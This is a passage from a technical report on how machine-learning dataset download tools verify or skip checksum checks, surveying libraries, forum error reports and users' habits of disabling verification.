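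The client therefore has the correct digest before the download starts, but uses it only as a file name. If someone altered the archive at the delivery network without changing its length, an HTTP client would store the altered archive under the original's digest. Someone who saw that file name in the cache might reasonably assume that a program had computed the digest from the stored file.

The same code does compute SHA-256 in one situation, to save bandwidth. If a user downloads to a chosen folder that already contains the file, but the client has no record of how it got there, the client hashes the existing file. If the digest matches the hub's, the client keeps the file and skips the download. Otherwise, it fetches a new copy and doesn't hash that one.

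The size error message also gives users an innocent explanation, network trouble, and recommends trying again. That explanation is nearly always correct, because an attacker can easily make a tampered file match the expected size.

Other clients for the hub make a similar choice. HfHub, a third-party client for the Elixir programming language, can verify a SHA-256 checksum after the download, but this option is off by default.

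### The hf cache verify command

In late 2025, Hugging Face added the `hf cache verify` command in *huggingface_hub v1.1.0*. The command compares files on disk with their checksums on the Hub, and it works on the cache or any folder the user names.

According to the proposal by the developer hanouticelina (2025), the command requests the list of files for one version of the repository, matches them with the local files, then computes and compares a hash for each. It uses SHA-256 for large files and Git's SHA-1 for small ones, which the repository stores directly in Git. In the running example, it would use SHA-256 for the archives and probably SHA-1 for labels.csv.

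According to Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, if any hash differs, the command lists the mismatches and exits with an error status. It only warns about missing or extra files unless the user adds --fail-on-missing-files and --fail-on-extra-files. A reviewer of the proposal had argued for this default because people often download only part of a repository, and it is sensible for them. A group that wants strict verification of a complete dataset needs both options, because otherwise an unlisted images-4.tar will only trigger a warning.

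The command gets the expected hashes from the hub when the user runs it. Like Xet's file hash, it can therefore detect changes made at the delivery network, on the way to the client or on the client's disk, but not changes made at the hub. It also lets the user specify an exact commit.

Two kinds of intermediary can defeat the hash check. An organisation's intercepting proxy could alter both the archive and the list of hashes. The client's HF_ENDPOINT setting can also replace the hub's address with another, such as a mirror's. The mirror then supplies both the files and the hashes, just as one server did when the student fetched SHA256SUMS and the archives from it.

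The command runs only after the download, so a script should call it before anything opens the files.

### TensorFlow Datasets

TensorFlow Datasets, a library from Google, downloads a dataset's original files and converts them to a common format. For each dataset, its code lists the web address, size and SHA-256 digest of each file. The contributor who adds a dataset creates this list by running the download once with the register_checksums option, which records the digest of whatever arrives. This is trust on first use, except that the contributor's first download determines which files every later user will accept.

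When a user downloads the dataset, the library computes each file's digest and stops with a NonMatchingChecksumError if the digest differs from the recorded one. It leaves the rejected file in a temporary folder so someone can examine it.

If the list has no digest for a file, the library accepts the file. Setting `force_checksums_validation` to True makes this an error, but the default is False. The default helps developers of new datasets, who have no digests yet. A group that only uses finished datasets loses little by turning the option on.

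Another option, verify_ssl, controls whether the library checks the server's certificate and is True by default. Turning it off is less dangerous here than in most tools if the list has a digest for every file, because a substituted archive would still fail the digest check. With no digest and no certificate check, the library would accept any file from anyone who could intercept the connection.

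By default, the library downloads some datasets as copies that Google has already converted. The recorded digests are for the original files, so they can't verify the converted ones. The user then has to trust the connection and Google's storage.

### torchvision, Keras and scikit-learn

PyTorch's torchvision stores MD5 digests in its code for datasets such as CIFAR-10 and automatically checks downloads against them. If a file has no digest, the checking function treats it as intact as long as it exists. For years, when the library found such a file on disk, it printed "Using downloaded and verified file" without having checked the file's contents.

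In the 2025 code, its loader for SBU, a list of about a million captioned photographs on Flickr, checks the list against an MD5 digest but downloads every photograph without a digest check.

According to Tonic, a library of datasets for brain-inspired computing, torchvision's developers strongly recommend moving from MD5 to SHA-256. Tonic's SHA-256 function is modelled on an experimental part of torchvision. Torchvision's standard CIFAR-10 code still uses MD5, which is adequate against an attacker who tampers with the download in transit.

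Keras's get_file checks a download if the programmer supplies a digest. It treats a 64-character digest as SHA-256 and any other as MD5. The Keras documentation recommends supplying a digest, but the function also downloads files without one, and a beginner's first example usually includes only a URL.

Even Keras's built-in loaders don't all check digests. In the 2025 code, the loaders for MNIST and CIFAR-10 pass a SHA-256 digest to get_file, but the loader for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, passes none. Someone who sees Keras reject an altered CIFAR-10 archive could easily conclude that it protects every dataset. Keras's CIFAR-10 loader fetches the same archive from the same Toronto server as torchvision's, but checks it with SHA-256 rather than the weaker MD5, the only digest listed on the publisher's page.

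Scikit-learn, a library for simpler kinds of machine learning, is the most consistent of the three. It stores a SHA-256 digest in its code for each file that its built-in datasets need, and raises an error if the download doesn't match. Its function for datasets from OpenML, a public repository, is an exception. The expected MD5 digest comes from OpenML, so the check can detect a damaged file but not tampering at OpenML.

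After checking the digest, scikit-learn converts many of these datasets to its own format and deletes the original. Later runs load the converted copy without checking a digest. If an intruder replaced that copy, the library would not detect the change, and loading the file could run the intruder's code because the format is based on pickle.

### img2dataset and download scripts

By default, img2dataset, the usual tool for downloading images from lists of URLs, computes a SHA-256 digest of each image and stores it with the image's metadata, but does not compare it with anything. This is easy to mistake for an integrity check, but the digests only record what the client received, including any image that a domain's new owner supplied.

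To check the pictures, the user has to set the verify_hash option, specifying the type of hash and the column that contains the publisher's digests. The tool then checks each picture before resizing it and rejects any that doesn't match. This is the right design, but a user must know that the column exists. Someone who turns the option on for an old list will also lose many genuine pictures, as happened with Conceptual Captions.

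Many researchers instead use a short script that calls wget or curl. Both programs check the server's certificate on an HTTPS connection, but neither checks a digest in ordinary use. One such script downloads COCO's training images over plain HTTP. If a server returns an error page, curl by default saves it under the archive's name and reports success.

A script's author can add a line that runs sha256sum, a standard program for computing and comparing digests. The script must also be written to stop if the check fails. Otherwise it will show a warning and continue, because a shell script normally runs its next line even after a command fails.

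Older versions of curl could check a download against a digest in a description file called a Metalink. In July 2021 the developers disclosed that curl reported a mismatch in its output but left the bad file on the disk, where another program could open it. They removed the feature instead of fixing it.

### Twelve downloaders for two face datasets

The defaults above belong to well-maintained libraries. Carlini and colleagues also looked at programs people had written to download particular datasets. They chose PubFig and FaceScrub, two lists of URLs of photographs of well-known people, because both had digests before the study began, so anyone writing a downloader could have used them.

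Only one of the six downloaders examined for FaceScrub, and one of the six for PubFig, could check the digests. The FaceScrub downloader checked them by default, while the PubFig downloader required the user to turn checking on. The other ten ignored the digests.

Twelve programs is a small sample, and the results are from 2023 or earlier. They also don't measure how many people used each program. If nearly everyone used the one FaceScrub downloader that checks digests, most FaceScrub users were protected. Still, this is the most direct evidence available that publishing digests isn't enough, and it suggests that publishers should supply a downloader that checks them.

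### Digests that users can't find

Some users want to check their downloads but don't know how. In the hub discussion *File checksums*, jwkirchenbauer asked a dataset's publishers for a list of checksums like those for The Pile and RedPajama, two large text collections. The user was downloading many files at once with wget and aria2, a similar program, and found it difficult to verify them.

A member of the Hugging Face team replied that the digests already existed, because the hub's storage names each large file by its SHA-256 digest. This is correct, but not obvious to someone who wants a list of digests to check a folder of downloads against. Publishers could avoid the question by putting a manifest of digests beside the data.

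### Mismatches without an attacker

Users often report checksum errors on forums, and almost all the reported causes are not malicious. A common cause is downloading a web page instead of the data.

A user of TensorFlow Datasets 4.9.4 could load MNIST but not EMNIST, a larger set that adds handwritten letters. The file from NIST's website should have been 535.73 MiB, but the library received only 110.12 KiB. It saved the file as "itl", the initials of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, so the old address probably redirected to the laboratory's web page.

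Google Drive causes a similar problem because it shows a warning page before delivering a file too large for its virus scanner, and a download tool may save that page instead of the file. This seems to have happened in *Cannot download the cnn_dailymail*, which reports an error with a popular set of news articles whose link led to a page titled "Google Drive - Virus scan warning". *NonMatchingChecksumError when loading cnn_dailymail dataset in Google Colab* (Tkag0001, 2024), dated 30 November 2024, reports a checksum error for the same dataset that persisted after an upgrade to a development version of the library.

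MNE-Python, a library for analysing brain recordings, rejected a download of a standard brain model because its MD5 digest was wrong. According to *fsaverage hash value mismatch*, the developers traced the problem to a change at the site that stored the file and corrected the address in their code. The library had deleted the rejected download "for safety", which protects the user but would have destroyed the evidence if there had been an attack.

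A correct file can fail a checksum check because the expected digest is wrong. In *Dataset_infos.json getting cached?*, someone preparing a Microsoft dataset for the hub regenerated and uploaded its metadata. A fresh download then failed the checksum check, apparently because the library was still using an old copy of the metadata.

A host can also change an archive's bytes without changing the files inside. On 30 January 2023, GitHub changed the program that compresses its automatically generated source archives. This gave the archives new digests, and build systems rejected them. GitHub soon reversed the change. A publisher can avoid this problem by uploading a finished archive instead of relying on one that the host generates for each request.

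None of these mismatches came from an attack, but some correctly flagged a wrong file. The EMNIST check, for example, kept a web page out of the training pipeline. When the metadata is outdated, however, the check blocks a genuine file, and only the publisher can properly fix the mismatch.

### Why repeated errors lead people to turn checks off

A user who has seen several harmless mismatches will reasonably expect the next one to be harmless. Let *p* be the chance that an attacker altered a particular download, and *f* the chance that an unaltered download fails the check. If the check detects every attack, then

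P(attack | mismatch) = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Suppose, for illustration, that attackers alter one download in 100,000 and that 1% of unaltered downloads fail the digest check. Only about one mismatch in 1,000 would be an attack. If publishers and maintainers reduced the false alarms to one in 10,000 unaltered downloads, about one mismatch in eleven would be an attack, and users would have a much better reason to investigate.

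The low figure explains why people use rejected files but doesn't justify it, because an altered archive looks like any other mismatch until somebody examines it. The file's size and type are a good place to start. A small web page in place of a large archive probably means a broken link. An archive of the right size that unpacks normally but has the wrong digest is more suspicious, although a new release can look the same.

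Software sometimes encourages users to ignore a failed check. When Hugging Face Datasets finds a checksum that doesn't match, its error message includes instructions for ignoring the error by setting the verification mode to no_checks. For someone with a deadline, that is the quickest way to get the program running.

Users give each other the same advice. One discussion on the hub concerned a dataset in which one part had 8,705 examples but the metadata listed 7,618. A commenter blamed the library's version and recommended the old option for ignoring verification. The error came from the example count, which even BASIC_CHECKS includes. The option might well have solved that user's problem, but it also turns off the last check left on by default.

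TensorFlow Datasets users may be tempted to get around a failed checksum check by turning on `register_checksums`, an option meant for contributors. It replaces the expected digest with the digest of the file just downloaded. If an attacker supplied that file, the library will accept it from then on and reject the genuine one.

When a digest check fails, the error message could include the expected and actual digests and file sizes, along with a link to the publisher's current manifest. Older TensorFlow Datasets messages include a note that the publisher may have updated the files and a request to report the problem or send a correction, which fixes the digest for everyone.

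However, repairs can take time to reach users. In the Gigaword discussion, a maintainer fixed the download address and explained how to load the corrected version. Another user, who had heard that the problem was solved, then reported the same error. Until a fix reaches them, users can only wait, find another copy or turn the check off. Fewer will turn it off if the library makes it easy to find another copy.

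### Comparing digests by eye

People who check a download by hand often compare two digests on the screen. *Towards Usable Checksums* (Cherubini, Meylan and colleagues, 2018) reports an eye-tracking study in which over a third of participants missed a mismatch when comparing checksums for software downloads.

The participants knew that they were supposed to compare checksums, which probably made them more careful than someone at home. But they were downloading ordinary software, and an engineer who handles digests every week might do better. Neither point suggests that comparing checksums by eye is safe. A program catches every mismatch, even if an attacker has matched the first and last characters.

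Cherubini and colleagues proposed that web pages include the expected checksum in the download link, so that a browser extension can compute the file's checksum and compare the two automatically. This removes the human error, but it still depends on the web page listing the correct checksum. Dataset libraries can do the same thing more easily, since they already control both the download and the code that opens the file.

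### How often people skip checks

The defaults are well documented, but how often dataset users skip checks is largely unknown, and no large survey of machine-learning researchers seems to have measured it. Most users of any software keep its default settings, so it is a fair guess that the Hugging Face Datasets library does not check most downloads made through it, though some organisations verify the files afterwards with their own systems.

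Forum posts are a poor basis for estimating how often digest checks are skipped. People post when an error stops their work, and a tool that never checks digests doesn't produce these errors, so the posts overrepresent tools that check and datasets whose digests are out of date. The posts also don't show how many readers followed the advice to turn verification off.

Server records don't show whether clients checked the digests either, because the comparison happens on the client's computer. A publisher can count how many clients downloaded its manifest, but some of those clients may never have opened it, and clients that didn't download it may already have had the right digests in their code.
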